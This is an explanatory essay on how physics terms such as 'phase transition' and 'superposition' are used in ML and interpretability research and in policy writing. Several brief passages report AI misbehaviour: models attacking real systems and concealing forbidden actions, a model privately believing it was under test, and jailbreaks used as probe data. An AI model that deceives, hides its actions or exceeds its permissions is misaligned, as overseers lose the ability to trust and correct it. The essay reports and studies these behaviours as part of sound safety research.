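A steep drop in the loss does not by itself indicate a phase transition, because a network with two weights can produce one. In the earlier example with the loss ½(ab − 1)², if both weights start at 0.01 and the step size is 0.01, the output ab takes about 350 steps to reach 0.1 and only about 220 more to reach 0.9. If the weights start at 0.0001, ab takes about 810 steps to reach 0.1, but still only about 220 more to reach 0.9. The rise would look more abrupt on a graph of the whole run, although the equation is the same.

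The plateau occurs because the loss is flat at a = b = 0 and the weights move away from that point very slowly at first. This is the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how things move near points of balance and doesn't require a free energy or a large number of parts.

Elhage and colleagues described some drops in the toy model's loss as "energy level" jumps. In a large model whose features all ended up in opposite pairs, they tracked the fraction of a dimension each feature occupied during training. Some features switched suddenly from one fraction to another, and the loss dropped at the same moments, slightly the first time and more the second. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many such small jumps.

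Features don't have energy levels in the physical sense, because a feature can occupy any fraction of a dimension, while an electron in an atom can have only certain energies. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, so the fraction passes through intermediate values during training.

The best-known sudden change in language models involves induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once in a text, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry". Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers for *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They measured how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token (a word or word fragment) of a text than on the 50th, which reflects how well the model uses earlier text. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to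 about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Induction heads formed in the same period, when the loss curve also had a small bump.

Ordinary one-layer models can't form induction heads, and they showed no such change. When the researchers altered the design so that one layer was enough, the change appeared in one-layer models too. This is good evidence that induction heads cause the improvement in small models, but it doesn't settle whether the change is a phase transition. The total amount of training doubled over that window. The researchers also had far fewer snapshots of their large models than of their small ones, so they couldn't have seen whether the change sharpens with size.

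Grokking looks even more abrupt. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on tasks such as modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. One network answered its training examples almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps, but needed close to a million to do as well on examples it had not seen.

Neel Nanda and colleagues examined this change in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 percent of the possible pairs. They found that the trained network represents numbers as angles on a circle and adds the angles, at a few different frequencies. They could therefore measure the mechanism directly by keeping only those frequencies, or removing them, and checking the loss.

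The mechanism grew gradually from about epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while the network still answered new examples poorly. Its answers improved sharply only in the last stage of this slow change, over the next 4,600 epochs, when the penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorized.

Hong and Hong recount that Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel derived a first-order transition for grokking in a simplified two-layer network, where one minimum corresponds to memorizing and another to the general rule. The two results are compatible, because you can know which minimum is favored without knowing how gradually a network moves toward it.

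These different meanings came up in the comments on a 2023 announcement by Timaeus, a new AI safety research organization. Its program, developmental interpretability, is based on the idea that phase transitions organize learning, and Timaeus hoped that detecting them could help prevent dangerous capabilities. It conceded that nobody yet knew how common the transitions were, but treated their existence in neural network training as established.

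A commenter questioned whether even this applies to networks larger than toy models. The commenter wrote that S-shaped loss curves were plentiful but none was clearly a phase transition as physicists define it, and that the formation of induction heads probably had nothing to do with the minima of any energy. One of the researchers behind the pentagon study replied that Bayesian transitions are first-order in the physicists' sense, while dynamical transitions belong to the theory of dynamical systems, and accepted that the link between the two was not obvious. The researcher also granted that nobody had established Bayesian transitions in larger networks, but was reasonably confident that they exist. The commenter ended by asking authors to say whether they mean "s-shaped loss curves" or "some more precise notion".

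That request is reasonable and easy to meet. A defender of the broader usage could reply that loss curves are also a poor way to rule transitions out. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who established the research agenda Timaeus works on, calls training and test performance "lagging indicators of phase transitions", because the learning coefficient seems to change earlier. Researchers in the program later split the induction bump into two parts, with heads that attend to the previous word beginning to form in the first and the rest of the induction circuit in the second. This supports looking beyond the loss, but unless an argument also connects a change in the learning coefficient during training to a free energy, that dynamical transition shares only a name with physical ones such as the freezing of water.

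### Scores that jump because of how they are counted

The term "phase transition" is weakest when applied to benchmark scores. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent and likened them to phase transitions. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how the tasks were scored.

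Suppose a task has a ten-digit answer and a model earns a point only if every digit is correct. If the model gets each digit right half the time, independently, it scores about 0.1 percent. At 90 percent accuracy per digit it scores 35 percent, and at 99 percent it scores 90 percent. Steady improvement on single digits therefore looks like a long period of near-zero scores followed by a sudden rise.

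Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted how many changes would turn the model's answer into the right one, instead of requiring an exact match, performance improved smoothly with model size. With a larger set of test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In the BIG-Bench collection of benchmarks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option highest. They also produced apparent emergence in image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

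They did not claim that every jump is an illusion. All-or-nothing scores can be appropriate, since a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number is useless. But a jump in such a score is not evidence of a phase transition, because the score can jump while everything inside the model changes smoothly.

Hong and Hong tried to avoid this problem. They trained a small transformer on Shakespeare from five different random starts, for 600 epochs each, and regularly had it generate text. They counted a word as correct if it occurs in the training text, and measured how evenly correct words were spread through the output. Several of their measures changed together around epochs 230 to 250, although the loss curves stayed smooth. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 letters to 2.5, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed.

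They argue that these measures are continuous, so the objection to all-or-nothing scores doesn't apply. This is only partly true, because the measures all depend on sorting words into correct and incorrect, and one wrong letter usually makes a word incorrect. They also normally had the network output its single most probable character, so a rise in the right letter's probability from 49 to 51 percent can change the output from a wrong letter to the right one. Some of the suddenness may therefore come from how they produced and counted the words. They did find a period of rapid change that didn't show up in the loss, but the number of different correct words kept growing quickly until about epoch 400, and the study doesn't tie the change to a free energy.

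### Transitions derived in an infinite limit

The best case for the strict sense comes from a theory of how attention learns to copy. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a single attention layer that has to output the previous symbol at each position in a sequence. The first of the two heads in an induction circuit does the same task. They described the attention pattern with two order parameters, the amount of attention spread evenly over the sequence and the amount that goes to the previous position. The control parameter is the number of training sequences.

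In ordinary transformers, a function called softmax turns attention scores into positive shares that add up to 1. With softmax, the theory has two minima, one for even attention and one for copying. They become equally deep at about 300 training sequences, where there is a first-order transition in which the best solution jumps from one to the other and the loss drops abruptly.

Linear attention, a simpler version that theorists often study, behaves differently. Somewhere between 20 and 100 sequences, even attention grows continuously from zero. Reversing the signs of both order parameters does not change the effective energy, so the network must settle into one of two equivalent solutions, much as a cooling magnet settles into one direction. This is a second-order, or continuous, transition. The loss then levels off and falls again as the network gradually shifts to copying. This second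 fall is not a phase transition, because the symmetry is already broken and no new singularity appears. So a plateau followed by a fall in loss can be a phase transition in one network and a smooth crossover in another.

Lavie and colleagues state clearly that they let the model's internal dimension go to infinity, and then the sequence length and the assumed noise together. The effective energy contains a large factor that concentrates the probability on the best pattern, as the number of molecules does in a glass of water. They compared the theory with finite networks, some trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and others sampled from the Bayesian distribution. Both kinds of network followed the predictions closely, including how the transition point shifts with the length of the sequences and the number of symbols. For linear attention, they reported only the training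 runs that reached the best minimum.

This is a Bayesian transition that also meets the strict definition. It does not yet explain abrupt learning during a training run, because each point on Lavie and colleagues' graphs comes from a separate network fully trained on a different amount of data. They conclude that nothing observable signals the softmax transition in advance. But in their theory, the copying minimum exists before it becomes the best one, so someone who could measure the landscape might be able to predict the transition. Their networks also have one layer and learn from labeled answers, whereas an induction circuit needs two layers and forms while a model predicts text.

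One theory of weight matrices does predict a phase transition during training. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) considers a linear network that starts with random weights and is trained to imitate a very simple target. It tracks the eigenvalues of the network's weight covariance matrix, which measure how strongly the weights act along particular directions. The eigenvalues of a large random matrix fill a band with sharp edges. Training shrinks the random part of the weights and strengthens the part that matches the target, and at a critical time one eigenvalue separates from the band. Physicists first observed this kind of transition in disordered magnets, and it is sharp only in the limit of infinitely large matrices.

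For a square matrix with a standard random start, the separation happens when training has halved the initial weights, which takes about 69 steps at a step size of 0.01. Every step in this model lowers the loss by the same 2 percent, before and after the separation, so the loss curve has no plateau or sudden drop to mark it. Park and colleagues report a similar separation in simulations of deep networks trained on real data, though they can't derive it exactly for those networks.

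## Did the vocabulary help or misdirect research?

A borrowed word can be useful even if its physics doesn't carry over, as long as it helps researchers ask good questions. "Superposition" has the best-documented record. Researchers who accepted the superposition hypothesis trained sparse autoencoders to find the hidden features, and by 2025 this method took up a large share of the effort in mechanistic interpretability. Google DeepMind's team then moved away from the method, and Anthropic's team changed its priorities in 2026. The hypothesis and the method explain most of what went right and wrong, and there is very little evidence about the effect of the word itself.

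### From the hypothesis to the method

If every activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, researchers can try to work out the set by collecting enough activation vectors. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues called this "solving superposition". Researchers could train models without superposition, find the directions in an ordinary model afterward, or combine the two. Most chose to look for directions in ordinary models. In December 2022, three months after *Toy Models of Superposition*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published the report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.

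Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, presented the reasoning as a conditional. If one accepts the superposition hypothesis, then the natural approach is dictionary learning, which looks for a set of directions that can rebuild the data from a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder is an approximate way to do this. Its first layer calculates an activation for each learned feature, using a weighted sum, a bias and ReLU. Its second layer multiplies each feature's direction by that activation and adds up the results. Training minimizes

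|x − x̂|² + c Σ fᵢ

where x is the original activation vector, x̂ is the rebuilt one, fᵢ is the activation of feature i, and every direction has length 1. The first term penalizes errors. The second charges a price c for each unit of feature activation, so most features stay at zero on any given input.

The penalty also distorts the result. Suppose a layer has a single feature, whose value on some input is 10. With c = 5, the value Templeton and colleagues used, the total is lowest when the autoencoder's activation is 7.5, and any feature with a value below 2.5 comes out as zero. Now suppose that "red" and "square" have perpendicular directions and often occur together, each with a value of 1. Two separate features add 2c to the total, but a single "red square" feature adds only about 1.41c. The autoencoder may therefore learn a "red square" feature even if the network represents color and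 shape separately.

### What sparse autoencoders found

Anthropic's team had already tried the method on a one-layer model. Templeton and colleagues applied it to the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, and trained three autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's original activations. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 2 percent of the features in the smallest autoencoder and 65 percent in the largest never became active, which left the largest with about 12 million working features. Some of the inactive features may respond to things too rare to appear in the sample.

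Some of the working features were surprisingly abstract. Many responded to the same idea in several languages. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. Other features responded to sarcasm, errors in code, or deception. When the researchers changed a feature's activation, the model's behavior usually changed to match, most famously in the version of Claude that kept mentioning the bridge.

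Templeton and colleagues pointed out that a feature for lying may show only that a model represents the concept of lying, not that it lies. They also said that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether it captured the model's computations. They used the training loss to choose between autoencoders but had little confidence that it was the best measure.

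*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) treats this history as a success to imitate. Theorists proposed a hypothesis, tested it in a toy network and then scaled it up into a practical tool, which the paper calls "an attractive scientific pipeline". Several of its authors work at Principles of Intelligence, the organization behind PIRAMID. The team wants to repeat the process with renormalization, which physicists use to relate descriptions of a system at different scales. A physicist might replace each small block of atoms in a magnet with one averaged atom, then adjust the forces between blocks so that the coarser description still predicts the same measurements.

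When an autoencoder gets larger, a single "scientist" feature may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The list of features therefore depends on the size of the autoencoder, which is awkward for anyone who expects a fixed list. Greenspan and colleagues compare this to renormalization in physics. They suggest treating size as a kind of resolution, which should match the finest detail the network has learned. They don't claim that networks are strictly renormalizable, and the comparison doesn't yet include an equation that predicts when a feature will split.

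Their praise is more justified for the early steps than for the last one. The toy model showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, but it couldn't show that a sparse autoencoder would find the features of a language model.

### Dark matter and circles

Researchers call the part of an activation vector that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct "dark matter", but they borrowed only the name from physics. Astronomers infer dark matter from its gravity because they can't see it, whereas researchers can calculate an autoencoder's error by subtracting its reconstruction from the original vector.

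Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark found in 2024 that a linear formula could predict about half of this error from the original activation vector. The rest seemed to contain fewer features that an autoencoder could still learn, and larger autoencoders mostly did badly on the same passages of text as smaller ones. Making autoencoders bigger is therefore unlikely to remove all of the error.

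The part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct affects the model's predictions. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the damage from replacing the activations at one layer with an autoencoder's version of them. The predictions typically became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This estimate is a rough extrapolation in a forum comment. Bushnaq also explains why the usual figures make the damage look smaller. Papers usually report a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 and a rise from 4.5 to 5.0 both as half a unit, but the first is much worse because the last improvements in a model take the most computing power.

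Some of the error comes from the method, since the penalty on activations shrinks features even when the hypothesis is exactly right. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the method on artificial data with known features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of those features, so the method can fail badly even when there is a definite set of features to find.

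Other results count against the simplest form of the hypothesis. In 2024 Engels and colleagues reported that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Each day is about 51 degrees from the next, so adding three days means turning by about 154 degrees, which takes Friday to Monday. Two directions are enough to describe the circle, but neither means much without the other. A sparse autoencoder might use seven directions, one for each day, or some other number that depends on its size. It isn't clear whether the model has one, two or seven features here.

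A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the circle still lies in a plane, and that the vectors in this plane still add to the rest of the activation vector. But the hypothesis also assumed that every feature is a single direction on a list that someone could count, and the circle contradicts this. The physical meaning of "superposition" doesn't support that assumption, because physicists can split the same wave into parts in many ways. Someone who took this meaning seriously would have been less inclined to expect a unique list.

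### Google DeepMind's test

Sparse autoencoders are hard to evaluate because nobody knows the true features of a language model. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested them on the practical task of detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They compared the autoencoders with linear probes, each of which is a single weighted sum of activations, with weights learned from labeled examples.

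The training set had 4,046 prompts, some of them disguised with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's safety training). The main test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of words in a dangerous question. The researchers expected a probe built on a few autoencoder features to ignore accidental patterns in the training set and so do well on this test.

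The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training set. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on activations rebuilt by the autoencoder than on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information needed for the task. The features were useful only for revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, for instance in how often they ended in brackets.

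Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar result in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Probes built on autoencoder features did worse on average than logistic regression, a standard statistical method, in every condition tested. Simple methods could also match other apparent successes of autoencoders, such as spotting poor data. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warned that better reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

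Smith and colleagues gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them, though they expected the method to remain useful for exploring strange behavior. The blogger agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, calls this announcement the apparent turning point. The change had broadened by December 2025, when Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solutions they could measure directly.

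Smith and colleagues left the cause of the failure open. The model might have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe was combining many smaller concepts and the autoencoder was working as intended. That would count against the hope that a list of basic features contains whatever people want to look for. Or the model might have the concept and the autoencoder failed to learn it, which would be a fault in the method. Neither explanation undermines the idea that directions carry meaning, because the winning probe is itself a direction. The test would also have had the same result if everyone had called the method sparse coding from the start.

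### A return to neurons

A more basic challenge came in October 2026 from Cammarata, who helped introduce the idea. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote, misread its evidence. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the car feature back out of the dog neurons, and knows of no second published circuit of the same kind.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. At least 99 percent of the neurons in the new version's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. When Cammarata made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds. If a shortage of space causes superposition, smaller networks should combine more unrelated features, so this is a serious objection to that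 explanation, at least for networks that classify images.

In the essay, Cammarata blames the hypothesis for changing how people did research. Once researchers believed that networks were tangled, they began training a second network and studying that instead of the original. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, give the same history and add measurements from a language model. When they switched off all but the most active 7.8 percent of the neurons in use on each token, the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. All of them work at the interpretability company Goodfire.

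*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides independent support. It examines what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model is active for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

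The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) has already challenged the case for neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. These counts show how much work it would take to read a large model neuron by neuron, but not whether each neuron has one meaning.

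Superposition could also occur outside the neurons. A transformer's layers communicate through the residual stream, a vector to which each layer adds its output. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to overlap in the residual stream, where space is scarcer, but not in the neurons, where the interference would be too noisy. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream, so readable neurons don't show that the superposition they were looking for was absent. Linsefors still thinks superposition is not a very useful concept in practice.

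If Cammarata is right about neurons, the field missed several years of work on them because of the superposition hypothesis. The word "superposition" may have contributed by making a guess about one circuit sound like an established phenomenon, but Cammarata's argument doesn't depend on this, since researchers would have had the same reason to avoid neurons if *Zoom In* had called its finding "feature packing".

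### Anthropic's new priorities

According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how models work by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now puts more weight on research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

The reasons have little to do with superposition. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more of what matters. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. These needs would exist even if sparse autoencoders had worked perfectly. Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven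 difficult to reach, which counts against the original ambition but isn't evidence against any particular assumption behind it.

The team has had more success in translating activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a language model. One copy describes an activation vector in words, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards them for an accurate reconstruction. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped show that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so.

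Like a sparse autoencoder, this method converts activations into a form that is easier to read, then reconstructs them from it. But it uses sentences instead of a list of directions, so researchers don't have to decide how many features the days of the week count as. Because the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods.

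### Grokking and other puzzles

There is less evidence on whether "phase transition" helped or misdirected research, because no method as prominent as the sparse autoencoder grew out of it. The closest criticism is about the choice of research problems. In *Position*, Jeffares and Van Der Schaar (2025) argue that researchers often treat each surprising phenomenon in deep learning as an isolated puzzle and invent an explanation for it alone, though in many prominent cases there is little evidence that the phenomenon occurs in real applications. Their examples include grokking and double descent, in which the error on new examples falls, rises and then falls again as a network grows.

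"Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable" argues that there is little evidence that phenomena such as grokking occur in practical applications, but that they are still good places to test broad theories of learning. By that standard, calling grokking a phase transition can do harm if the name makes one odd curve look like a discovery that needs its own theory. The name can be useful when the theory comes with it, as in the derivation by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, which applied general methods from statistical physics to grokking. The criticism doesn't apply to everything that people have called a phase transition, because some sudden changes, such as the formation of induction heads, do happen in ordinary language models.

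The research habits that Jeffares and Van Der Schaar object to are also common where nobody borrowed a word from physics. Their third main example, the lottery ticket hypothesis, takes its name from gambling. It is the idea that a large network contains a small one that could have learned the task alone.

### The same mathematics under other names

Interpretability researchers could have reached sparse autoencoders without the word "superposition". Shi and colleagues note that sparse coding and compressed sensing study the same recovery problem. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse coding to build small patches of natural photographs, each from a few learned elements. These elements resembled the edges that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

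People had also applied this mathematics to language before *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared. Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to split word vectors into about 2,000 recurring directions. In 2021, a year before the toy model, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun did something similar with the activations of a transformer. Their subtitle described the activations as a "linear superposition" of factors, using "superposition" in the ordinary sense of a sum.

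Much more work followed after 2022. By then, the toy model had given a simple explanation of why features might overlap, Anthropic was promoting the problem, "superposition" had become a familiar name for it, and language models had become far more important. Any of these changes could have drawn people in, and they all happened at about the same time.

A different name might have changed some of the questions researchers asked. Like the toy model, a sparse autoencoder reads out features with a simpler calculation than the search methods of compressed sensing. Researchers who called their problem "sparse recovery" might have checked sooner whether that simpler calculation was enough. But this is speculation, and Elhage and colleagues did discuss compressed sensing. The older names also wouldn't have prevented the main disappointments, because sparse coding looks for a list of directions too.

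To test whether the word "superposition" influenced research, a study could compare papers that use it with papers that don't. All the papers would apply sparse dictionaries to neural networks, come from the same years and cite the same earlier work. If the papers that use the word more often assumed that each feature is a single direction, or less often tried a simple baseline, the word might be partly responsible. This would be better evidence than a count of how often the word appears, since most papers that use it also rely on the theory. An experiment would give stronger evidence still if researchers new to the field read the same description of overlapping features under different names and then proposed what to study next.

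Nobody appears to have published either kind of study. The best evidence so far is what people in the field recall. Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap all say that researchers moved away from neurons because of findings that seemed to show neurons were unreadable, and because of the theory that explained those findings.

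## What policymakers and the public take from the words

Officials and newspaper readers rarely see the physics words in the form researchers use. Two prominent texts written for officials use "emergent" instead of "phase transition". Writers who explain "superposition" to lay readers compare it to an alphabet or talk about brain scans. These versions cause some confusion, though not with quantum physics.

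### From "phase transition" to "emergence"

In 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, argued in a blog post that AI systems would keep changing qualitatively as they grew. His inspiration was the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Steinhardt used "emergence" for any qualitative change caused by an increase in scale, and reserved "phase transition" for sharp changes. Uranium is an example of a phase transition because a chain reaction needs a critical mass, whereas the division of labor grows gradually as a larger town lets more people give up farming for a trade.

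Later in the same post, Steinhardt used "phase transition" for both slow and sudden changes, which his own definitions had kept apart. He applied the term to four developments in AI, and the first was the rise of machine learning once data storage became cheap. That change took years, as a gigabyte of storage cost more than $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. He dated the four developments to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concluded that trends would break more and more often, though he admitted that his list was probably biased.

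Jason Wei and colleagues cited Steinhardt's post in their 2022 paper on emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, tells this history for officials and separates two meanings of "emergent". In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent if it is hard to work out from the parts, like the behavior of an ant colony. Every ability of a language model is emergent in this sense, because nobody programs the abilities one by one. In the newer sense, an ability is emergent if it appears suddenly and unpredictably as models grow.

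Wei and colleagues formally define an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. The definition doesn't require the ability to appear suddenly or unpredictably. CSET compares this to professional basketball players, who can do things they couldn't do at age five but learned to do them through many small improvements.

Suddenness and unpredictability are also different. Water freezes abruptly but predictably at 0 °C, and people can fail to foresee a change whether or not it is abrupt. Steinhardt has run forecasting competitions on AI, and according to CSET, researchers who made predictions in 2021 badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022. Their predictions in 2022 for the following year were much more accurate.

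If AI abilities appear suddenly but at a known scale, regulators can set a threshold just below that scale. If nobody can predict when they will appear, any threshold is a guess, and frequent testing makes more sense. Taken literally, "phase transition" suggests that the scale is known, while people who talk about emergent abilities usually have unpredictable ones in mind.

### What officials wrote and read

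The science committee of the US House of Representatives made AI look more predictable than the evidence allowed when it wrote that the paper by Wei and colleagues had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". This is the clearest misreading by officials that CSET documents. The committee was referring to the study by Schaeffer and colleagues, which found that many jumps in performance disappear under a scoring rule that gives partial credit.

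Schaeffer and colleagues hadn't claimed that every jump is an illusion, and Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scores could hide gradual improvement. Researchers devised the smooth scores after they knew where the jumps were. CSET gives the example of plans for biological weapons, where it is hard to think of an easily measured score that would show in advance when a model will become useful.

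Journalists have made the opposite mistake, taking the same research as a reason to expect surprises everywhere rather than to dismiss them. A voiceover on *60 Minutes* said that some AI systems were "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". As CSET points out, no scientific definition of emergence ever included the idea that models teach themselves.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by an international group of experts, is more careful. It defines emergent capabilities as sudden jumps and warns that they make planning difficult. It adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are, and that nobody can yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

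In this passage's odd example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. The jump follows a change in the prompt, so the weights can be identical before and after. The example shows how testers could miss an ability, and CSET uses the same technique to make that point. But it poorly illustrates the idea of a model crossing a critical size, as water crosses its freezing point.

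Whichever picture is right, the report recommends planning for several scenarios and warns policymakers against both underestimating rapid progress and overreacting to technical advances that may have little practical effect.

Such hedges are easily lost. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a German news summary, states without qualification that new AI capabilities "are unpredictable". It was summarizing the report's discussion of risk management, where the wording may have been blunter than in the chapter on future capabilities. Either way, a reader of the summary would not learn that experts disagree.

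Officials can understand the main message about interpretability, and act on it, without knowing physics terms such as "superposition." *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the field as techniques for understanding how models function and represent concepts internally. It notes that some companies already use these techniques to supplement their safety tests, but that it is unclear how much "unique, practical value" the techniques add.

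### Explaining superposition without physics

The explanations of superposition for lay readers discussed here don't bring in quantum mechanics. Their mistakes and simplifications are of other kinds.

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a widely discussed essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He recalls that most neurons in the company's early language models responded to "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts". He writes that the team "referred to this phenomenon as superposition", and explains that it lets a model express more concepts than it has neurons. That explanation is accurate, but he gives the name of a hypothesis to the observation it is supposed to explain, so a reader wouldn't guess that a neuron can respond to many concepts for other reasons.

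Amodei presents circuits as groups of features that show the steps in a model's thinking. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model first activates a "Texas" feature and then, through another circuit, "Austin". The example is clear without any reference to electricity. But he also expects to find millions of circuits in a model, and counting them would require knowing where each one ends, which researchers still decide by choosing a test and a threshold.

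Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, a two-page sheet for businesses, compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, which usually mean nothing alone but combine to form words. The comparison explains well why looking at one neuron may tell a researcher little. It also suggests how a few units can represent many concepts, since 26 letters spell every English word. But it doesn't show that features in superposition add together, or that a network can usually separate them if few are active. "Dog" and "god" use the same three letters, and a reader couldn't be expected to separate two words written on top of each other. The alphabet is closer to the four-neuron code that Olah described, in which each pattern of on and off neurons has its own meaning.

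*Superposition for Policy Specialists*, a chapter of an online course, says that superposition makes it hard to find or delete personal data in a network, or to identify where a bias comes from, because information overlaps. It also says that regulation is difficult partly because superposition leaves "no straightforward relationship between inputs and outputs".

Most of these problems would remain in a network without superposition. Even if no two features interfered, each could still be spread over many neurons, so nobody could find a person's address by looking at single neurons. The relationship between inputs and outputs would also remain complicated, because it comes from billions of weights and many nonlinear steps. A policy specialist who believed the chapter might expect regulation to become much easier once researchers had solved superposition.

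The chapter ends by calling AI systems "non-deterministic". This is true if it means that a chatbot can give two answers to the same question, because chatbots usually choose each word partly at random. Superposition doesn't cause this randomness, since a network with the same weights and input computes the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. A reader who knows superposition from quantum mechanics might connect the two, though the chapter doesn't.

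*Superposition is just dense directional encoding*, a December 2024 blog post, records one newcomer's trouble with the term. The newcomer complains that "superposition" is "more confusing than it needs to be" and probably deters people from entering the field, and proposes "dense directional encoding" instead. The post first equates superposition with the idea that directions carry meaning, which is really the assumption behind it, but later mentions that there can be more concepts than dimensions. This is one person's experience, and the newcomer allows that the account may still be missing something. The word confused this reader because it conveyed too little, and the post shows no sign of false ideas taken from physics.

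Researchers can also talk to the public without this vocabulary. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, an interview from September 2025, Naomi Saphra describes a language model that developed a type of internal structure and "immediately after that" got much better at some difficult points of grammar. She and her coauthors had published this kind of result in a paper with "phase transitions" in its title. The interview doesn't use the term, and readers don't need it. Saphra compares interpretability to evolutionary biology instead. She suggests that some structures in a trained model may be vestigial, left over from early training and no longer useful. She also says that "interpretability research should be interpretable", so she asks her colleagues to be precise about what their words mean.

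### An MRI for AI

The image most directly linked to policy comes from medicine. Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems in a model, such as a tendency to deceive. Developers would scan a model, correct its training and scan it again, as a doctor might follow the course of a disease. He was willing to bet that interpretability would make this possible within five to ten years.

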